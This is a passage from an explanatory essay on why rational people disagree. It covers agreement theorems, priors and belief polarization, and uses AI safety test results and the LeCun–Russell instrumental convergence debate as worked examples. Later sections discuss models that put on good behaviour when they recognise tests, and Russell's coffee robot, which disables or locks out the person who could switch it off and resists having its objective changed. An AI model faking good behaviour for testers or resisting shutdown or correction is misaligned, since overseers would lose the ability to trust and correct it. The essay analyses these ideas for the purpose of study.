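People's limited computing power is a more serious obstacle. Perfect Bayesians would have to keep track of every possible state. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate them. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much those people know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). He admits that this isn't practical. With ε = 0.25, 1/ε⁶ alone is 4,096, and no brain could carry out a number of steps exponential in that.

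*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning with a less demanding condition, *calibration*. Someone is calibrated if, when they say 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. In the paper's example, a doctor and a computer model exchange predictions about a new patient every day and afterwards learn what happened. Each has to be calibrated given the other's last prediction. For example, among the cases where the model predicts 70% just after the doctor has predicted 50%, about 70% should turn out positive. If both meet this condition over enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, and their final predictions are more accurate than their first ones. If they have to agree only on what to do, and exchange recommended actions instead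 of probabilities, 1/(εδ) rounds are enough. The 2025 paper adds conditions under which the final predictions are as good as the best that a chosen class of models could make from both parties' data.

Ruth and Owen could use something like this to predict product recalls, where there are many cases and results come in every year. They couldn't use it to settle the probability of an existential catastrophe, and they couldn't settle that with a bet either.

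### Which condition fails?

Perfect common knowledge is impossible for people who can never be quite sure that they have understood each other. But the theorem still holds approximately if you weaken this condition a little. Two people have *common p-belief* in something if each gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p that the other does, and so on. According to *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025), work by Monderer and Samet, refined by Neeman, showed that if people have a common prior and common p-belief in each other's credences, those credences can differ by at most 1 − p. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) gives similar bounds for another approximation of common knowledge. So if Ruth and Owen have common 0.95-belief in each other's credences, a slight doubt about sincerity could explain a gap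 of 0.05 but not one of 0.5.

Doubts about sincerity can be much greater among strangers or political opponents. Aumann noted that announcing credences makes them common knowledge only if people trust each other. He added that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant.

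A result by the economist Robin Hanson suggests that such suspicions are central to many disagreements. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considered two people who want to reason from a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates pass certain simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also disagree about as much about somebody's average error. Ruth and Owen would then have to disagree about something like how far Owen overrates firms in general. They can't settle this disagreement by exchanging more facts about the world, because average error doesn't depend on which state of the world is true.

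Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that people with a common prior can't publicly predict the direction in which they will disagree, so being able to predict it is a simple sign that two people don't share a prior. Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, who tells him she thinks it is 90%. Aaronson argues that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95%, because her opinion is evidence for Bob too.

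The word "publicly" is needed here. In the card game, Ruth can privately foresee that Owen will answer her first announcement of 1/2 with 1/3. But she couldn't say so aloud without revealing that her card is low, and then he would answer 1/2 instead. Someone who had heard only her first announcement would expect Owen to say 1/3 if he held any of three of the four cards and 1 if he held the other, which averages to 1/2.

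Most real disagreements fail this test badly. Ruth and Owen could both announce today, probably correctly, that in a month Owen will still trust firms more than Ruth does, whatever they tell each other in the meantime. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) report in *Diverging Opinions* that disagreements can also persist after they become common knowledge.

### Must honest people start from the same prior?

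Aumann traced the common prior assumption to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he still defended it in 1998. Hanson (2006) notes in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that others do not find the argument from rationality compelling, citing the economists Stephen Morris (1995) and Faruk Gul.

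Whether two rational people can have different priors depends on what you think rationality requires. Ruth can use the laws of probability to check whether her credences fit together, and Bayes' rule to revise them, but she can't derive a starting point from either. If rationality requires only obeying these laws, two rational people can have different priors. If it also requires a reason for every difference in credence, Ruth will have trouble justifying a prior that differs from someone else's, because she had it before she got the evidence.

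*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the assumption of a single prior over everything with smaller assumptions. One of the four conditions in its theorem is that any two people looking at the same situation form the same probabilities there. Suppose Ruth and Owen have the same file on one company and know nothing else relevant. If they would still give different probabilities that the company will delay a dangerous product, the condition fails.

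Aaronson considered an argument that people must have had a common prior at some point. Suppose Ruth and Owen differ because they had different teachers. Then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teachers were just more evidence. If they already differed because of their parents, the same reasoning applies to the time before their parents influenced them. Eventually only their genes are left to explain the difference, and it seems odd to trust an opinion you would not have had with slightly different genes.

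He was not convinced, and after finding that reaching agreement could take only a short conversation, he came to blame the common prior assumption. A Sunday school teacher, he wrote, is helping to set a five-year-old's prior over all possible religions for the first time, rather than helping her update one she already has. He also asked what could determine the one correct prior. If human genes determine it, we have to explain why a five-legged alien should start from a different one. If mathematics does, for instance by making simpler sequences of experience more probable, we still have to choose a way of measuring simplicity, and different choices give different priors.

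Different priors would matter less if evidence eventually outweighed them. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper about online persuasion, recounts Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 proof that two Bayesians' predictions will converge if they see the same endless sequence of evidence and neither has a dogmatic prior. But nobody has endless evidence about machines more capable than people, and Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayesians can keep disagreeing, or even move further apart, as their shared evidence grows.

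### Are most disagreements dishonest?

A person can escape Aumann's conclusion by assuming from the start that she reasons better than other people. In *Are disagreements honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) attribute typical disagreements to random influences on belief combined with self-favouring priors of this kind. But people seem to disapprove of such priors when they criticize somebody else. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, since people don't meet the standards they apply to others.

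Self-favouring beliefs seem to be common. Aaronson mentions an often-cited survey in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague. He grants that they could all be right, since a few terrible professors could bring down the average. But he assumes the respondents would have said much the same about their median colleague, in which case at least 44% of them would have to be wrong.

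"Dishonest" seems too strong for most of these people, because someone who has never noticed that she favours herself isn't lying. The charge fits better once she has noticed. If Ruth says Owen trusts firms only because of the family he grew up in, she should be able to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to her.

### Where did your prior come from?

Hanson's 2006 paper turns this demand into a condition on rational belief. In the usual models, everyone's prior is common knowledge from the beginning, so nobody can wonder where those priors came from. Hanson enlarges the model so that people can be uncertain about the origins of priors.

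Imagine Ruth at a time before she had any beliefs, when she didn't yet know which prior she or Owen would get. Hanson calls her credences from this imaginary standpoint her *pre-prior*. They cover both how the world is and how people acquire their priors. Write Q for Ruth's pre-prior, and suppose that she in fact got the prior p and Owen got the prior r. Hanson then requires that for any event E,

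Q(E | Ruth got p and Owen got r) = p(E).

He calls this *pre-rationality*. Ruth's prior should be the one she would reach if she started from her pre-prior and then learned which priors she and Owen had received. The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes pre-rationality as treating the details of your own creation like an update.

Owen's prior does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so once Ruth knows her own prior, his can give her no further information about E. Her own prior must be informative, because a different one would have given a different answer.

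Now suppose that Ruth and Owen had received each other's priors. By the same rule,

Q(E | Ruth got r and Owen got p) = r(E).

If Ruth thinks such a swap would have had nothing to do with whether E is true, then the two left-hand sides are equal, and p(E) = r(E). So she can't have a different prior from Owen about E and also believe that chance alone decided who got which prior.

Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they put this down to their priors, each has to believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where one really was more likely, and that the other's prior had no such connection to the truth. They can't attribute the difference in priors to ordinary genetic inheritance, because the genes they inherited have nothing to do with the size of the universe. So two people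 who agree closely enough about how their priors arose can't knowingly keep different ones.

### Two childhoods

Ruth and Owen's double crux was the sentence "Firms hold back a dangerous product without being forced to." Suppose Ruth's father was a factory inspector who came home with stories about accidents that managers had covered up. Owen's mother owned a small company and once recalled a faulty heater at a cost that nearly ruined her. The stories are evidence, so Ruth and Owen tell each other all of them. Afterwards, Ruth's credence in the sentence is 0.2 and Owen's is 0.7. They decide that the remaining gap comes from a basic attitude to people in business that each absorbed as a child.

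To be pre-rational, Ruth needs a pre-prior that gives the sentence a probability of 0.2 if she and Owen got the attitudes they did, and 0.7 if they had got each other's. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 7 to 3, which differ by a factor of about 9.3. So she has to believe that the odds of a swap against what actually happened were about nine times as high in a world where firms show restraint as in one where they don't. Owen has to believe that they were about one-ninth as high. Their beliefs about how corporate behaviour affected their own childhoods therefore differ by a factor of about 87.

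Neither of them could seriously say this. Corporate behaviour may well affect how many children grow up hearing about accidents, but it affects Ruth's chances of being one of those children no more than Owen's. If they both accept this, neither can keep their attitude merely because it is their own, and both 0.2 and 0.7 are in doubt. Hanson's condition doesn't determine what number they should move to, or how far Ruth should defer to an equally competent person who still disagrees after all this.

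Professional training is a harder case. Suppose Ruth learned her view of firms while studying economics and Owen learned his while studying organizational psychology. Ruth might say that economists have tested their assumptions about incentives against a lot of data, so their instincts about firms would have been different if firms had been different. This is a claim about the origin of her prior, and unlike the claim about childhoods, it could be true. It is also easier to investigate than human nature in general, because Ruth and Owen could look up what people in each field predicted about past product recalls and see whose predictions were more accurate.

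She would have to be careful about two things. If what she learned was a set of studies, she has information rather than a special prior, and she can give Owen the studies. And if she chose economics because she already distrusted managers, her training may have taught her to express a suspicion she got from her father.

### Objections to Hanson's condition

One objection is that a pre-prior is supposed to come from a position nobody has ever been in. Ruth learned everything she knows about childhoods and genes after she had a prior. Hanson answers by adding her background knowledge to both sides of the equation, so that the condition applies to what she believes given what she has learned about how priors arise. This fixes the mathematics, but she still needs some prior to decide what she has learned. Her pre-prior must also have come from somewhere, and if accidental origins discredit her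 prior, they may discredit her pre-prior too. At some point she has to rely on beliefs that she can't justify further.

That seems right as a reply to anyone who wants Ruth to justify her beliefs from nothing. It helps her less in the dispute about firms. She already believes that corporate behaviour didn't determine which of the two children she would grow up as, and she can see that this conflicts with her prior without first finding an ultimate foundation for her beliefs.

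Another weakness is that pre-rationality only requires beliefs to be consistent, and Ruth could make hers consistent in two ways. She could give up her special prior, or she could keep it and decide that fate placed her in a family of inspectors so that she would see the truth about business. Hanson rules out the second option by appealing to the ordinary science of inheritance and upbringing, so his argument works only for people who accept that science and apply it to themselves.

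Few people seem to have examined the argument in print. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that journals rejected the paper eight times before one published it, and that it had 17 citations twelve years later. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the paper not clearly right but worth careful consideration.

Aaronson objects that Ruth can work out what she would believe with Owen's prior and still not believe it. He thinks different priors are a large part of what makes two people different, though he doesn't call every prior rational. He compares the situation to Clarence Darrow's joke that he was glad he didn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it. The comparison may explain why people find it so hard to give up their priors, but Ruth's view of firms differs from a taste in food. Firms either hold back dangerous products or they don't, and a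 licensing law would apply to both Ruth and Owen, whereas each of them can decide separately whether to eat spinach.

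## How can the same evidence drive two people further apart?

Ruth and Owen began their dispute about firms with different credences, but two people who start with the same credence can also come to disagree because they learn the same fact. Suppose Ruth and Owen both think there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will be dangerously misaligned. A developer then releases a model that is more capable than its predecessor and behaves better in safety tests, for instance by lying to the testers less often. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet Owen's credence falls to 20% and Ruth's rises to about 52%.

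### One result, two likelihood ratios

Owen thinks that good conduct usually reflects a settled motive. If advanced AI were going to be misaligned, he would expect capable models to show signs of it already, so he gives better test behaviour a probability of only 30% in that case, compared with 80% if AI were going to turn out well. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, which lowers his odds of misalignment from 2:3 to 1:4.

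Ruth thinks people often put on good behaviour for observers. Her father, a factory inspector, used to find the guards back on the machines whenever the managers knew he was coming. If AI is going to be misaligned, she expects a more capable model to be better at working out what testers want to see, so she gives better behaviour an 80% probability. If AI isn't going to be misaligned, she sees no strong reason to expect the results to get better or worse, so she gives it 50%. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, which raises her odds of misalignment to 16 to 15.

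The belief they disagree about is an *auxiliary assumption*, a background belief that determines what someone takes a piece of evidence to show. Before the release, they could have compared credences, found that both were 40%, and concluded that they agreed.

### When neither is sure how to read it

Neither of them ought to be certain about what good conduct means. Suppose they accept that either view could be right, and agree on how probable better test behaviour would be in each case:

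| | AI will be misaligned | AI won't be misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct reflects motive | 30% | 80% |
| Conduct is put on | 80% | 50% |

They now differ only in how likely they think it is that conduct is put on. Ruth's credence is 0.8 and Owen's is 0.2, and both think it has no bearing on whether AI will be misaligned. Ruth averages the two rows, giving the bottom one four times as much weight. She gets a 70% chance of better behaviour if AI will be misaligned and 56% if it won't, so her credence in misalignment rises to about 45%. Owen, who gives the top row four times as much weight, gets 40% and 74%, so his falls to about 26%. They still move apart, but by 19 percentage points instead of 32.

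If q is someone's credence that conduct is put on, her likelihood ratio is

(0.3 + 0.5q) / (0.8 − 0.3q),

which is greater than 1 only if q is above 0.625. A person who thinks it slightly more likely than not that models put on their good behaviour, with q at 0.6, should still find the result very slightly reassuring. To be alarmed by good behaviour, you have to be fairly confident of an unusual claim, which is that a dangerous model would do better in the tests than a harmless one. Someone who merely thinks the tests are worthless should stay at 40%.

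The result is almost no evidence about the assumption itself. Better behaviour has a probability of 62% if conduct is put on and 60% if it isn't, so Ruth's 0.8 barely changes. If they learned some other way that conduct reflects motive, both would move to 20% and they would agree. So their auxiliary assumption is a double crux, though it made no difference to their credences until they saw the evidence.

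### What Bayes' rule permits

Psychologists call it *belief polarization* when two people with opposing views see the same data and both become more confident. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give a counterexample to the common view that this is irrational. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

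To find out when this can happen, they drew *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on another. They assumed that both people accept the same diagram and the same conditional probabilities, as Ruth and Owen accept the table, and differ only in their starting credences. If those differences can affect what someone expects to observe only by changing their credence in the hypothesis, the two people must move in the same direction. For example, a cholesterol test can't drive apart two doctors who agree on how often each of two diseases causes high cholesterol. But it can if blood sugar also affects what the test result means and the doctors disagree about the patient's blood sugar.

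To test whether such cases were exceptional, Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to three networks that permit polarization, running 20,000 trials for each of two ways of choosing the numbers. The two simulated people diverged in about 5 to 12% of trials. This shows that divergence doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities, but not how often it happens in real problems, since random numbers aren't a sample of those.

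Jern and colleagues also reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their existing views. Suppose a supporter believes that most experts are wrong about the death penalty, and that when experts are wrong, their bias makes studies come out either way. She would then expect conflicting studies if the death penalty works. With the probabilities in the paper, her credence that it works rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, while that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Nobody asked the original participants what they thought of experts, and Jern and colleagues claim only that this explanation can't be ruled out.

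Their own experiment gave them more control over what people assumed. They showed 417 people recruited online a chart of how many earlier patients had had each of four invented diseases, which belonged to two classes. Everyone then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the results named the most common disease in the more likely class and a rare disease in the other, so a Bayesian would dismiss the second result as an error and become more certain of the more likely class. In another, the results favoured the less likely class, so a Bayesian would become less certain. In a control condition, the results named only the classes.

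About 20% of people in the control condition became more certain. In the condition where Bayes' rule implied they should, the share was significantly higher, and it reached 43% among those who had first been told that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked to choose between them. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain, contrary to Bayes' rule. People's assumptions influenced which way they moved, as the theory predicts, but many people didn't follow Bayes' rule even when the subject was an imaginary illness.

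### Trust in climate scientists

People can wonder what agreement among experts shows, just as Ruth's father taught her to wonder what good behaviour shows. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, acceptance of human-caused warming rose most among supporters of free markets, who had been more doubtful at first. In the United States, the message raised people's estimates of the consensus overall, but strong supporters of unregulated markets lowered theirs and became less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet.

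Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers, with trust in climate scientists and support for free markets as additional variables. They attributed the reversal to active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of American conservatives. Indifference to scientists would have left these people's beliefs unchanged. People move in the opposite direction only if they see scientists' agreement as a sign of something like groupthink or conspiracy.

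A later experiment, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), found that information about the scientific consensus lowered strong free-market supporters' trust in both climate scientists and the contrarian scientists who dispute them. This counts slightly against the idea that these supporters were simply defending their own side, because the contrarians were on that side.

However, a network that fits the data can't show where the distrust came from. Someone might distrust climate scientists because of their record or because their findings could lead to regulations she would hate, and her belief would move the same way in either case.

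Such reversals seem uncommon. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* notes that consensus information has reduced polarization between parties in several cases. When *Contested science* measured individuals' responses to mixed evidence, 11.9% became more extreme in their existing view of climate change and 8.76% in their view of nanotechnology. If people respond to evidence about AI similarly, most disputes about it will persist because people barely change their views, and only a few because their views grow further apart.

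### Would more evidence settle it?

Suppose Ruth and Owen wait for hundreds more releases, and four in five behave better than the one before. Their table predicts exactly this rate if AI will be misaligned and conduct is put on, and also if AI won't be misaligned and conduct reflects motive. The other two entries predict 30% and 50%, so both people will eventually dismiss them. Each is then left with the ratio of their starting credences in the two remaining entries. For Ruth this is 0.4 × 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.2, which gives her a credence in misalignment of about 73%. Owen's is about 14%.

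They were 19 points apart after one release and are 59 points apart after hundreds. They now agree that the next release has an 80% chance of behaving better. But they can't learn from any amount of this evidence whether AI will be misaligned, which is what they want to know. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. If only half of the releases had improved, only one entry would have fitted the evidence, and both would have become almost certain that AI wouldn't be misaligned.

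Ruth and Owen were very unsure how to read the tests, but even a tiny doubt can leave two people more than slightly apart. The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016). They started from the standard case, in which two people know how often each kind of signal occurs in each state of the world, watch an endless public sequence of signals, and come to agree. They then made the two slightly unsure of those frequencies. As that doubt shrinks to nothing, each person becomes nearly certain of learning the truth. Yet for every such case, there is some way of introducing the doubt that leaves both nearly certain that they will still disagree by more than a fixed amount.

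Their main example can be restated with safety tests. Ruth expects a harmless system to pass 75% of an endless series of tests and a dangerous one to pass 25%. Owen expects 76% and 24%. Both allow a margin of a quarter of a percentage point. Both also assign a tiny probability to the tests having nothing to do with danger, in which case any pass rate is equally likely. Ruth starts with a credence of 2/3 that the system is dangerous, and Owen starts with 1/3.

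If the system passes 75% of the time, Ruth becomes almost sure that it is harmless. Owen had thought this rate nearly impossible for either kind of system, so he decides that the tests are uninformative and stays at 1/3. At 76%, Owen becomes almost sure that the system is harmless and Ruth stays at 2/3. At nearly any other rate they both keep their original credences, so the gap is never much less than 1/3. Before the tests begin, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

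Nobody has margins like these, but people do start to doubt a test when its results surprise them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest a fault in the measurements. Similarly, a model that never misbehaved in thousands of tests might make you doubt the tests.

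The theorem shows only that some small doubts prevent agreement. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome depends on how quickly someone's credence falls off for frequencies far from the one she expects. If it falls off quickly, as in a bell curve, a tiny doubt causes only a tiny disagreement. If it falls off slowly, as it tends to when someone is also unsure of her own model, a substantial disagreement can remain. And when the doubt is small enough, people who would have agreed in the standard case still come close together for a long time before they move apart. So the theorem probably doesn't explain why people disagree about AI now, after a few generations of models. It is better taken as a reason not to assume that more data of the same kind will bring them together.

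### How would you recognise motivated reasoning?

Owen and Ruth may suspect each other of *motivated reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence so that it favours a conclusion you would like to be true. He may think she wants to be alarmed, and she may think he wants to be reassured. The Bayesian account doesn't depend on what people want. Ruth could hope that the model is safe and still go from 40% to 52%.

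You can't tell the two apart just from which way someone moved, or even from her criticism of the evidence. In the death penalty study, supporters and opponents differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale when they rated how good and how convincing the studies were. Lord and his colleagues thought it reasonable to trust a study less because it contradicts what you already have reason to believe. They objected when people then used the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. But Jern and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian does this too when she dismisses the less likely of two medical test results. She goes wrong only if she ignores the dismissed result completely, instead of allowing some probability that it was right.

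A better check is to ask what the opposite result would have done to their views. In the version where each of them was sure how to read conduct, Ruth gave better behaviour a probability of 80% if AI will be misaligned and 50% if it won't. The probabilities of no improvement were 20% and 50%, so seeing none would have had to lower her credence in misalignment to about 21%. Owen's would have risen to 70%. If Ruth says that bad behaviour would have worried her as well, she was going to become more worried whatever happened, and no set of background beliefs can make that consistent with Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

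Ruth could reply that "no improvement" covers several results, and that a model that tried to sabotage its testers would alarm her, while one that made clumsy, honest mistakes would be a relief. That is a fair distinction, but some possible result still has to reassure her, because a Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is called the *martingale property*. Here, 0.62 × 0.516 + 0.38 × 0.211 comes to 0.40, her current credence.

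In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst uses this property to argue that standard Bayesian models, including that of Jern and colleagues, can't make predictable polarization rational. Ruth and Owen could have predicted that the release would divide them, since they would have ended at 52% and 20% after one result and at 21% and 70% after the other. But neither could have expected their own credence to rise or fall on average. Real people often can expect such a change in themselves. Someone who takes a job among people who fear AI may expect to be more afraid in a year, and by the standard rules she should either be more afraid today or stop expecting it. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst says that people's beliefs often drift in foreseeable ways as they sort themselves into like-minded groups. He thinks we should give up the standard Bayesian assumptions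 rather than conclude that these people are irrational.

It also matters when Ruth adopted her assumption. If she had been saying for years that people behave well for inspectors, she applied an old belief to a new case. If she first thought of it after seeing the test results, she may have chosen it because it supported the conclusion she wanted. The arithmetic is the same either way, so her motives could have influenced her choice of assumption before she started calculating. It would also help to know whether she uses the assumption when it is inconvenient, for instance when a charity she supports passes an audit. A perfect Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, so if Ruth's final view depended on which test she read about first, her auxiliary assumption couldn't be the whole explanation. This would not prove that she was motivated, because order also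 affects people who can only approximate Bayes' rule.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This should make both Ruth and Owen more suspicious, because a model can't put on a performance for observers unless it has some idea of when they are there. If models couldn't tell when someone was testing them, their behaviour in tests would be a fair sample of their behaviour in similar situations elsewhere, whatever their motives, and Ruth's assumption would matter little.

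Suppose Ruth and Owen agree that the news is twice as probable if conduct is put on as if it isn't. Ruth's credence that conduct is put on rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, and Owen's from 0.2 to about 0.33. Combined with the original release, this raises Ruth's credence in misalignment from 45% to about 48%, and Owen's from 26% to about 31%. Both move in the same direction, and most of the gap between them remains.

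They could reasonably disagree about the factor of two. Owen may think that a model trained on vast amounts of text, much of it about testing AI, will recognise a safety test as innocently as a student recognises an exam, and might then behave just as it would have anyway. Ruth will answer that the factory managers also knew it was inspection day, and put the guards back because of it. A history of factory inspections can't show whether a model has any similar reason to change its behaviour during a test.

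They need to compare how a model behaves when it judges that it is being tested with how it behaves when it judges that the situation is real. If it behaves equally well in both, Ruth should become less confident that its good behaviour is faked. She may object that it recognised the realistic version as a test too. To check this, the testers could measure whether the model can tell the two kinds of situation apart better than chance. If it can't, she could still say that it is hiding the ability, but she would then have to name another result that would reassure her. As with their check on firms, Owen should also settle his exceptions beforehand, such as scenarios that he would call too artificial to count.

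## Would an AI's motives resemble human ones?

Whether an AI model has any reason to behave well for an audience, as the factory managers did, depends on what it wants. Researchers have tried to work out what an AI would want from how humans and other animals acquired their motives, and from the mathematics of pursuing a goal.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the Facebook AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their account, intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals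 dominate others and leave more offspring, so we tend to associate intelligence with dominance. They argued that AI has no such history and will therefore have whatever goals its makers give it.

Other intelligent animals seem to support Zador and LeCun. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

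These comparisons make it doubtful that a clever animal must enjoy being in charge. But an agent can seek control without enjoying it, because control helps it get something else. This objection was the first reply LeCun got when he shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. He described its situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses among actions, each action leads to various states with known probabilities, and some states carry rewards. With probability p, a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses a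 button that disables the person. It therefore does better by pressing the button whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave it hatred or an instinct to survive.

This is an example of instrumental convergence, since continued operation, like money and other resources, helps with almost any goal. Another participant, Elliot Olds, made the same point about an AI told to earn as much as possible on the stock market. Russell said the problem affects any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, which he thought included nearly all AI at the time.

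Zador questioned whether disabling the person is the best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots solely to protect themselves. In Russell's model, let c be the probability that pressing the button backfires and the coffee never arrives. The robot should then press the button only if p is greater than c, and Zador thinks c would be large for any robot that people could still resist. An all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

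Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but few people would come up with it. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complains that none of the participants saw what they should have been debating. He says they needed to specify the agent's environment and possible goals, then ask how probable it is that seeking power is its best course, or that it learns to seek power. Russell's model proves that power-seeking can be optimal and Zador's reply shows that it needn't be, but neither establishes how often it would be.

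### How careful would the designers be?

LeCun agreed that the robot would have a reason to keep running until it had delivered the coffee, but he didn't believe anyone would build it. He compared the worry to worrying about cars without brakes. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he said, to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to leave a way to add more later. If the safeguards failed, he argued, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine designed only to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources.

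LeCun thinks we can learn nothing about machines from human ambition, but his case still depends on a model of human behaviour, because it assumes that the people who build the machines are competent.

In the coffee model, if the robot loses h for harming a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − h, and the robot will leave the person alone as long as h is greater than p. But it could also lock the person out of the room, which does no harm and is worth 1. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then they have to think of the next way around the penalties. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before they have got it right.

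LeCun and Russell disagreed about what Facebook's record showed. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people always correct their rules when bad side effects appear. They interpreted the same history differently because they made different assumptions about whether people could still correct a mistake in a more powerful system.

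LeCun argued that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia, by teaching children and by passing laws for adults, companies and governments. He granted that laws occasionally fail with companies and governments, but thought machines should be easier to correct because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies as a threat to humanity, yet they foresaw global warming decades ago and outwitted everyone else to keep selling fuel.

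Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, worried that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If he was right, part of the dispute was about how much risk is tolerable, which facts about people or machines would not have settled.

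Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about how likely it was that someone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective that couldn't be modified. This comes close to a double crux. But Russell's argument applies here too, because a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing that objective to fetching tea. LeCun suggested that equally capable AI systems could set the objectives, but then someone has to get those systems' objectives right.

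LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans mostly live and feed alone, so they have little to gain from ruling others. People are a better test because they plan years ahead, depend on one another, and could often get more of what they want by lying or stealing. Most people usually don't, and anyone who expects machines to be ruthless should be able to explain why.

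### Approval reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, tried to explain human decency in December 2025. He expects ruthless AI, meaning AI that does whatever brings about the future it wants. He finds the usual explanations of human decency unsatisfying, including the idea that people aren't clever or reflective enough to be ruthless.

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with an innate reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of other things. He calls one proposed part of this function *approval reward*, which makes real or imagined approval from others rewarding in itself. He attributes it to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, but these groups are still hypothetical.

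In Byrnes's example, you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, your brain produces a reward signal, and if she seems displeased, it produces a negative one. So you come to want her to like you and what you do. The signal then generalizes to similar situations, including ones where you only imagine what Zoe would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day. He thinks it explains why people seek credit and status, avoid blame, feel proud of following a norm when nobody is watching, and want to punish those who break it.

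An ordinary reward signal would not have this last effect. Suppose you secretly press a reward button each time you notice your robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following rules, because nothing it does unseen affects its reward. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it responds only to what an agent outwardly does. Approval reward also responds to thoughts. Zoe can't read your mind, but the reward function is part of your brain, so a shameful plan can feel bad before you act on it.

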